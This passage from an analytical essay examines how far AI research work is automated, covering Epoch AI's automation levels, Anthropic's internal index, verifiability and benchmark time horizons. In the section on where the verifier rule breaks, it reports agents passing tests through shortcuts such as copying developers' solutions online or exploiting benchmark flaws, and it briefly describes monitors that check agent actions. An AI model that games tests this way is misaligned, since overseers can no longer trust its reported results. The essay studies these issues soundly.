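| Median researcher | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI alone | +9 | +1 | 17 |
| AI with a top human strategist | +9 | +3 | 29 |

A forecaster who tested only tactical taste and put the result into the single formula would predict a value of about 50, three times too high. If taste is split into two parts, the forecaster would need a test and a slope for each, and would have to let people and AI divide the choices between them. The split would also change the date at which human researchers become obsolete. In the single-scale model, AI would replace a researcher three standard deviations above the median after about 17 months, when its overall score passes that researcher's, but it would need nine years to match the top human strategist.

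The forecast can also be too low. If AI gained three standard deviations a year in both parts, its value per experiment after three years would be about 160, about three times the forecast of 50.

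## Lists of research tasks and ratings of how far each is automated

A forecaster who splits research into coding and taste has only two numbers for everything an AI researcher does. A more detailed approach is to list the tasks that make up the work and rate how much of each task AI already does.

Economists who study automation usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 jobs. For example, they have used it to estimate what fraction of American workers have jobs that language models might change a great deal. The entry closest to a researcher at a leading AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which lists 15 tasks. Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), argues that these tasks are much too broad. The first task on the list is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software",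 which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

In the project on reversed digits, that one line would cover both writing the program that generates the sums and working out whether reversal changed the tokens. If AI did the first well and the second badly, any single rating would be wrong about at least one of them.

### Eight researchers describe their work

In an earlier attempt to break the work down, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) asked eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities what they did at work and how much of it AI would take over. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Six stressed the importance of planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these took little time compared with coding and debugging. Even those who had moved into planning and management spent much of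 their time on engineering.

Owen then showed them examples of tests for AI agents. In one test, the agent had to change a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to the others, so that it looked at fewer tokens, then retrain the model and measure the effect. How much time such an agent would save depended on the researcher's own work. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on variants of this change, said it would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

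Their forecasts for the next five years differed just as much. Two expected agents to write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, two expected coding assistants to have only a modest effect on research, and four were in between. All eight expected AI to automate mainly engineering. Eight people are too few to give reliable percentages, and most said they had little confidence in their predictions. But five of them suggested measuring partial automation instead of asking only whether an agent can finish a task alone, and later lists in effect followed this suggestion.

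### Epoch AI's list

Epoch AI published its list in June 2026 because it thought forecasters were extrapolating whatever was easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete. It points out that fine-tuning a small model differs from coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success. A forecaster can use a list of tasks to check which parts of a researcher's job a rising benchmark score covers.

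The list has more than sixty tasks, which Epoch AI drew from earlier literature and its own brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives its six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. These closely match the six stages of a research project, from choosing a question to writing up the results, but they describe the work of a whole company. "Run" has three subcategories: monitoring training runs and tests, including fixing runs that go wrong; keeping large computer clusters working; and keeping the models that customers use fast and reliable. A researcher with ten small training runs would need only the first.

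Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It would split "run the experiment", for example, because AI could launch training runs long before it could tell a harmless fluctuation in the results from the start of a failure. Epoch AI also made finer divisions for tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

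It considered arranging the list by the phases of a model's development (pre-training, post-training and use) instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times, and others would not have fitted into any phase.

Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The examples in the right-hand column below are made up.

| Level | What AI does | Watching a training run |
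|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | A researcher watches the graphs |
| AL1 | Helps occasionally, for instance by looking things up | The researcher asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the results, and the researcher reads the plots |
| AL3 | Does large chunks under close direction | AI suggests causes for a fault, and the researcher picks one and says what to try |
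| AL4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | AI finds the fault and prepares a restart, and the researcher approves it |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault, restarts the run and carries on |

The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, which it calls "quite subjective". The levels are in order, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. An average of 3 could describe a laboratory where every task is at AL3 and people direct everything closely, or one where people have handed over half the tasks (AL5) and do the rest almost unaided (AL1). Reporting what share of the work has reached a given level is safer than reporting an average.

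### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic rated how far its own research was automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index measures the first of these, using Epoch AI's levels. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

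Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, makes clear that the 90% includes the 26%. So between 64% and 74% of the work was at AL3, where people still make the decisions and combine the pieces. Headlines about the work that Claude "leads" omit this share, which is by far the largest.

The rise from under 1% to 26% could also exaggerate how much changed. Suppose each piece of work has an exact level, such as 3.4, and these levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If the average rises from 2.84 to 3.68, the share above 4 rises from 1% to 26%, and about 91% of the work is then above 3, close to what Anthropic reported. A general improvement of less than one level can therefore produce a 26-fold increase. Under the same assumptions, a second improvement of that size would raise the share above 4 to 85%.

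Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal work records, including Slack messages. These records probably miss some kinds of work, since two researchers who settle a project's direction over lunch may leave no record of it, while an agent leaves a detailed one when it fixes a bug. If researchers tend to choose questions in conversation, the index will undercount this work and make research look more automated than it is.

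Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might give too much credit to an agent that describes its own contribution confidently. Changing the rating model could also change the results even if the work stayed the same. People could check the ratings by rating a sample of the same records without seeing the model's. In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o's ratings of test questions agreed closely with those of five people, but working out who did what on a project from scattered messages is harder.

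Outsiders have begun to look at Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, not how much of the work AI does. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

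### Where supervision ends

The finding that no work is at AL5 depends on how one defines full autonomy. Epoch AI's list applies AL5 to individual tasks, so an AI system that looked after training runs unaided would qualify for that task. Mint describes a more demanding standard, under which AI would go through most of the research cycle alone: it would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. By that standard, Claude could do many small tasks without help and still have no work at AL5.

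The boundary between AL4 and AL5 also depends on how closely people check the output. At AL4, a person is supposed to supervise, correct and approve it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. If people skim the output or approve it unread, work rated AL4 may be close to AL5 in practice.

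Software also does part of the supervising. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, about 50 of which reach people. Employees also check the work they asked for. But the levels were designed for a person supervising an AI system, and they include no way to rate work that other software supervises.

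### Counting tasks or counting hours

Turning a list of ratings into one percentage means deciding how much each task counts. Suppose a team spends 100 hours a week on ten tasks. Eight take five hours each, and AI leads them all at AL4. The other two take 30 hours each, and people still do most of the work. AI leads 80% of the tasks, but those tasks take only 40% of the hours.

The count also depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. If one of the two long tasks is split into four, AI leads eight of 13 tasks, or 62%, though the work is the same. Epoch AI's extra divisions around taste would also lower AI's share in a simple count, because they add tasks where automation is probably low. Weighting by hours avoids the problem, because the four new tasks still take 30 hours in total.

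But the hours people spend on a task change once AI takes it over. If the eight short tasks then need only half an hour of supervision each, they take up four of the 64 hours that people still work.

| Basis of the percentage | Share that AI leads |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 80% |
| Number of tasks, after splitting one long task into four | 62% |
| Hours the tasks took before AI | 40% |
| Hours people spend on them now | 6% |

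An index that used current human hours would fall as AI took over more of the work. An analyst could instead weight each task by the hours it took in a fixed year, much as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Counting agents' hours would not solve the problem, because an agent's hour is not like a person's. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

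In AI research, weighting tasks by hours may well raise the automated share. The researchers Owen interviewed spent most of their time on engineering and expected AI to automate it first. If coding and debugging are two of ten tasks but take 60% of the time, automating both gives an automated share of 20% by count and 60% by hours.

Measuring tasks by hours gives little weight to short decisions with large consequences. A researcher may choose a question in an afternoon and spend three months answering it. That afternoon is less than 1% of the project's hours, but a bad choice wastes the rest. One could weight tasks by importance instead, but people who disagree about research taste will also disagree about the weights.

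The best choice depends on what the percentage is for. The hours that tasks took before AI are a reasonable guide to how much labour AI could save. They don't measure how much faster research goes, because that also depends on bottlenecks in the rest of the work. Whether a laboratory could do without human researchers depends on the tasks with the lowest ratings, however few hours they take.

Raj and Mint both describe Anthropic's 26% as a share of "work" without saying whether that means tasks, hours or something else, so the figure doesn't show that Claude has taken over about a quarter of what researchers used to spend their time on. The rise from February to August does show that Claude leads more of the work than before, if Anthropic used the same method both times.

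### Tasks that appear and disappear

AI also changes which tasks exist. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising a study's main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems might pass results to each other another way. The task would then disappear before AI had automated it, and a list that still included it would show a gap in automation that no longer mattered.

New tasks also appear. Wilmers and colleagues describe a growing amount of "meta-work", in which employees build tools to monitor and supervise their agents. Business Today reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A list of an AI researcher's tasks written in 2023 would probably have left it out.

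In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers were also using AI for tasks they had previously neglected. Such new work can raise the automated share even if people keep doing everything they did before. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally large tasks, and AI leads none of them. If AI then makes 35 more tasks worth doing, such as tidying old code, and leads them all, its share rises to 35 out of 135, or 26%, although it has not taken over any of the original 100.

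This could explain some of the rise at Anthropic, but probably not all of it. Since AI does at least large chunks of more than 90% of the work, it must also have changed much of the older work. Publishing one figure for a fixed list of tasks and another for everything the company does now would help separate the effects.

### Work between the tasks

Separate ratings don't capture how tasks affect one another. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment also learns how the experiment could go wrong, and uses that knowledge later to interpret the results. Based on some of the researchers' answers, Owen suggested that the need to know implementation details might limit automation in practice. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that they would lose technical skill and become worse at supervising Claude. If the engineers are right, raising coding from AL2 to AL4 could make people worse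 at the tasks they still do, and the ratings would not show this.

Psychologists who study work object more broadly to the focus on tasks. HumRRO, an American research organisation, reviewed 19 prominent studies of AI's impact and found that most concentrated on tasks and paid less attention to what makes someone good at a job as a whole. Two researchers can do the same sixty tasks equally well, but only one may notice that a result from one project solves a problem in another. Noticing such connections would be hard to add to the list as a task, because nobody can assign it or say when it is finished.

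The list also assumes that AI will do research in roughly the way people do. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would miss. Suppose an AI system improved its training methods by trying a million small variations and keeping whichever worked, without forming a hypothesis. An analyst looking for AI that chooses promising hypotheses might rate that task at AL0, even while the system was making discoveries.

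## What makes a research task easy to automate

Epoch AI's ratings record how far AI has taken over each task, but they don't explain why AI took over some tasks before others. Seven properties make a research task easier to automate:

1. It has a clear and cheap test of success.
2. The test gives its result quickly.
3. The task is short.
4. The knowledge it requires is written down.
5. It depends little on local context, such as why a team set up its code in an unusual way.
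6. Mistakes cost little.
7. It needs no scarce computing power or physical work.

### A clear and cheap test

Some tasks take much longer to do than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which can take a long time to solve but is easy to check once finished. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for most people would take years.

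Wei's rule is that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He calls this the verifier's law, though "verifier's rule" suits it better because it has exceptions. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes a few seconds
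- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them

In the project on reversed digits, a model's accuracy on long sums meets all five criteria, but the project's value meets almost none of them because researchers may disagree about it for years.

Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark is unlikely to become popular unless it meets the first four conditions. Few popular benchmarks therefore test hard-to-check work, so AI's record on benchmarks can't show that it does worse on such work.

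People can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading a program to see if it works is tedious, but once a programmer has written good tests, a computer can check any number of attempts. In research, this preparation may be harder than the task itself. Before an AI system can search for a better way to train models on arithmetic, a researcher must decide which sums to test, how much accuracy matters compared with cost, and what counts as cheating.

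### Why a test helps twice

Developers first use the test in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the highest-scoring attempts. If an expert needed half an hour to judge each attempt, judging 100,000 of them would take about 25 years of full-time work. A test that ranks solutions is especially useful when a model fails every time, because it can show which failures came closer, whereas a pass-or-fail test would give the model nothing to learn from.

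The second benefit comes after training, when an agent can use the test to check its own work and try again. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt. With a perfect test and 50 attempts, it has a 99.5% chance of finding a solution. Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on this principle. For example, it has searched for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A solution to a single problem like this is valuable in itself, so the method doesn't have to work on any other problem.

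Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few retries would help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

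Retrying also magnifies the faults of an imperfect test. Suppose a test passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of an agent's attempts are correct, 69% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% are correct, the figure drops to 17%, so on a hard problem an agent that keeps trying until it passes will usually end up with a wrong answer. One remedy is to combine a quick check with a more thorough one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* shows that the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts solutions that score above the upper threshold on the quick check, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the thorough check only for those in between.

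### Fast feedback and the race to speed up code

An agent that makes its attempts one after another can make 1,440 in a day if each test takes one minute, but only ten in a month if each attempt needs a three-day training run. Wei thinks iteration speed explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Anthropic has a task with very fast feedback. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

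This is strong evidence that AI has become very good at improving code towards a fixed goal. But the human and machine figures are hard to compare, because Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in several weeks. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not speed up by the same factor.

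A second experiment shows how much the starting code matters. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model in the shortest time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 successive improvements. METR gave six AI models the code from the 78th improvement and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need about 16 hours for each 1%, so these gains would have taken a volunteer two or three working days. Newer models may do better.

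The test in the speedrun was still objective and took few resources to run, but it no longer gave a clear signal. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but METR found that their gains were random noise. A timing error of 1% hardly matters when a typical improvement is 50%, but it can hide a real improvement or produce a false one when a typical improvement is only 1%. A task can therefore become harder to check as the work on it gets better.

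### Reproducing published research

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) requires more varied work. An agent has to reproduce a paper's results from the paper's code and data. In the hardest version, it gets no instructions beyond a README file. It must install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output.

Anthropic puts AI's success rate on CORE-Bench at about 20% in 2024. On the benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 78% with Claude Code as its harness, and 95.5% after people corrected the automatic grading. With other harnesses, the same model scored no more than 42%. Kapoor announced in a December 2025 post, reproduced on the project's *Insights* page, that agents had solved the benchmark.

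After agents succeeded on the benchmark, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found errors in 15 of its tasks and shortcuts in 20. Scores stayed high on their corrected set of 39 tasks, with one agent solving all 39 and the next four solving 38 each. Two agents also solved all of 19 further tasks, most of them from engineering and physics, so the ability extends beyond the fields in the original benchmark.

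Five of the researchers also reproduced results from 20 papers themselves, in 50 sessions, half with an agent and half without any AI. Sessions without AI took 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The trial was small and measured speed without checking whether the reproductions were correct.

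CORE-Bench is a favourable case for automation because its creators chose papers whose code they had already managed to run. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, Claude Code reproduced 20 of the 33 biomedical papers that relied on computation. An agent can't run unpublished code, and papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as those with restrictions.

Other scientific benchmarks are far from solved. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested on Terminal-Bench's first set of 70 tasks from the natural sciences, mathematics and engineering, completed 30% of them. This doesn't contradict Wei's rule, which is about what AI will eventually do. Scores on CORE-Bench were below 30% in 2024.

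### Length and the time horizon

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never corrects an error, it will complete 22 steps about 80% of the time, but 69 steps only half the time. Tests along the way help because the agent can fix a mistake before building on it.

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. To estimate the length of most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. The horizon reflects how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

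METR found it increasingly hard to measure the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than that. Estimates of shorter horizons also depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original set.

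In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended than earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. By the same account, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

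GPT-5 had mixed results on tasks of similar length, so length alone doesn't determine difficulty. Comparing short tasks with long ones can also mislead, because they often differ in other ways. In LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?*, Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on short analyses of single cells and 25% on long analyses of how cells are arranged in tissue, but some of the gap may come from the difference in subject.

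METR also scored its tasks for what it calls messiness, counting 16 ways in which real work tends to be less tidy than a test. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier ones. According to a summary by deep-diver, the longer tasks in METR's original set averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15.

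Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, few have tight limits on resources, and very few penalise mistakes. Most of these properties make work easier to automate. A horizon of 16 hours therefore applies to unusually favourable work, and a model's horizon for messy research could be much shorter.

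### Unwritten knowledge

Language models learn mainly from text, so they have had little chance to learn what researchers never write down. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, makes this central to a theory of which research tasks a social scientist can delegate. Zhang rates tasks on their codifiability (how far explicit rules can capture the work) and on how much tacit knowledge they require, meaning knowledge that people can't fully put into words. For example, an AI system can write a competent plan for a study of residential segregation, but it can't tell whether the field's leading scholars find the idea interesting or tired.

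Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to automation when results are easy to test. Strong Go players can't fully explain their best moves, but AlphaGo could learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. Researchers can sense when an idea is stale, but there is no similarly easy test of that judgment, so a model can't learn it through practice in the same way.

Local context is different, because people could write it down but often haven't. A team may know that one of its datasets has mislabelled entries, or that a strange setting prevents a crash. METR tried to measure how much such knowledge matters by giving outside contractors some tasks from its own software projects. chrisg777 reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers.

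METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people who, much like those contractors, are new to them. If the same ratio applies, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. So an agent with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of an experienced researcher's work.

Figures from inside AI companies also support this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Local knowledge might account for a factor of ten, which leaves a factor of three or four for messier work and other causes. The exact ratio for OpenAI is uncertain because Naam applied his own correction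 for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Companies can give agents local context through access to their documents, code and messages. A lack of local context is therefore easier to fix than a lack of tacit knowledge, at least where someone wrote the context down.

### Costly mistakes and scarce resources

An agent's error rate matters more when mistakes take longer to fix. Suppose an agent saves a researcher two hours on each task but gets 5% of tasks wrong. If a mistake takes ten hours to fix, the researcher still saves an average of 1.5 hours per task. If it takes 100 hours, because it ruins a long experiment, the researcher loses an average of three hours per task.

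The researcher could avoid most of that loss by checking only the doubtful results, but agents are poor at identifying them. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

Expensive work may need a success rate of 99%, and nobody has a good measurement of how long a task AI can complete at that rate. METR (2026) explains that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

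Retrying is impractical when each attempt uses scarce resources. Trying 50 versions of a program costs $100 if each run costs $2, but $50 million if each run costs $1 million. The second search is too expensive, so someone has to predict which version will work before running it. Physical experiments also limit retries. An agent can design a thousand cell cultures in an afternoon, but the cells still take days to grow, and a person or robot has to look after them.

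### Where the rule breaks

Work can pass its tests and still be unfinished. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to make 18 real changes to two large open-source projects. Its work passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, including four that had passed, and found none that the projects could use as it stood. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job.

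The finding rests on only four attempts by a model from early 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by mid-2026. The finding is still useful because it explains how a benchmark score can rise faster than AI's usefulness. The tests measured whether the code worked, but the projects also needed code that other people could maintain.

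An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. In METR's study, several attempts succeeded only because the agent had found the developers' own solution online, and METR excluded them. In the 20 CORE-Bench tasks with shortcuts, an agent could find the answer without reproducing the paper. A test that is easy to run can be used for training and repeated attempts, but if it has a shortcut, training strengthens the habit of taking it and retrying gives the agent more chances to find it. Nadgir and colleagues explain that such flaws were hard to spot earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to exploit them. A test may therefore become unsound as models improve.

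METR's measurements from November 2026 include work that no automatic test can grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Wei's rule better than the record of solved benchmarks does, because METR looked at tasks with and without such tests. But the tasks without tests also require more tacit knowledge than most coding, so the lack of a test may not be the only reason for the poor results.

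When a research task has no automatic test, developers can try using an AI judge instead. If that works well, the advantage of verifiable tasks could shrink. Anthropic uses Claude to judge whether Claude Code has done what its staff asked. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, reaching 76% in May 2026. However, a judge from the same family of models may miss the same mistakes as the agent.

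### Eight tasks compared

Zhang argues that every stage of a project includes some work that researchers can delegate and some that they should keep. The reversed-digits project fits this view, since its coding included a design judgement.

The table below scores eight tasks from machine-learning research on the seven properties. "Yes" means the property is present and makes automation easier. The scores are rough judgements about a typical project. The last column gives Zhang's ratings of codifiability and tacit knowledge for the closest task in social science.

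| Task | Cheap test | Fast feedback | Short | Written down | Little local context | Cheap mistakes | No scarce resources | Codifiable / tacit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a small training program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | High / low |
| Reproduce a paper from its code and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | High / low |
| Write code for a new experiment | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | High / medium |
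| Review the literature | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | High / low |
| Draft a paper | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Medium / medium |
| Look after a large training run | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Not rated |
| Explain an unexpected result | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Low / very high |
| Choose a research question | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Low / high |

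The two approaches mostly agree, but they differ on literature reviews. Zhang recommends delegating them because the steps are easy to specify and the material is in print. Yet nobody can quickly check whether a review has missed the most important paper or trusted a weak one. Zhang partly concedes this, noting that covering the literature is not the same as understanding it.

A classification with only two properties can miss other things that make a task hard to automate. Looking after a large training run may be fairly codifiable, because engineers could write down much of what they do when a run fails. But a wrong decision can waste weeks of computing time, and a company can't repeat the run 50 times to find out which response works best.

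## Choosing questions, judging ideas and predicting results

Some research tasks have no easy test, and choosing a question is the clearest case. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect generating research ideas and deciding which to pursue first. To measure this kind of judgement, researchers must first decide what counts as a right answer. They have tried experts' preferences, citations, the papers a field went on to publish, the results of experiments, and hindsight.

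### What experienced researchers prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton count an answer as right if it matches the preference of an experienced AI safety researcher. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal got scores from four of them, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

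The first round of scores was almost useless as a standard, because when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, and this rate is the human score.

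The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. On 92 pairs, a random guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. The best score, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is at the edge of that range. A single guesser would score at least that high about 4% of the time, but there is a roughly even chance that at least one of 19 independent guessers would. The true margin of error is wider, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, four of which appear ten times each.

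So 60% is weak evidence that Fable 5 judges proposals better than chance, and no evidence that it beats Kimi K3, which scored 59%. The evidence that it is worse than the researchers looks stronger but depends heavily on the four common proposals. The overall gap is 17 points, or about two and a half standard errors. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

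The human score also has problems. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the benchmark largely tests whether a model shares that person's taste. Baig and colleagues also had a model sort 129 disagreements between researchers by their main cause. In 23% of them, the researchers expected different results, for example on how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Careful reading prevents misreadings and experiments could show whose expectations were right, but neither can establish how much weight novelty deserves.

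The models' errors also seem to come partly from how they weigh novelty and importance. Five leading models' judgments of which of two proposals was more novel had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but almost none with the models' own preferences. The models favoured the proposal they rated as more important, and those ratings hardly matched the researchers' choices. When two proposals answered the same question, the models also tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy by an average of 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

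In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in a selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the judges that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. The researchers had picked the two from 40 that the AI system wrote, so the 37th place partly reflects human taste.

### What the field cites and publishes

Citations offer a way to test research taste without recruiting experts. The project that split taste into strategic and tactical parts ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast each gained citations in its first 15 months. Its developers gave AI models a short description of each paper's idea, asked them to choose between pairs, and turned the choices into an Elo ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the citation ranking.

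No people took the test, so it doesn't show that the models have worse taste than researchers. Perhaps nobody can predict citations from a paragraph. Even the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers, who read whole papers, gave the accepted ones scores that were almost unrelated to later citations. The test also used only 38 papers, and with so few, chance alone can produce correlations of about 0.3 in either direction. Every paper had at least 20 citations, which excluded the failures that should have been easiest to spot.

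Even with a human baseline, citations would not be a good measure of taste, because they also depend on the authors' fame, how fashionable the topic is and how easily others can reuse the method. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) nevertheless trains one model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then uses that model to reward another for its research ideas. This could produce ideas that people cite, but it also pushes the second model towards ideas that resemble past successes, and an original question may not resemble any.

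*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI-generated proposals with papers researchers published in 2026 in four areas of AI and computing. Since researchers also differ from one another, the benchmark uses the overlap among their papers as the human level. Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, overlap with the human papers averaged about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. Sets of proposals up to 17 times the size still fell far short of the human level.

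The models were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers later used. This shows that AI proposals differ from human ones, but not that they are worse, because a good proposal on a problem everyone neglected in 2026 would score badly.

### Predicting which idea works

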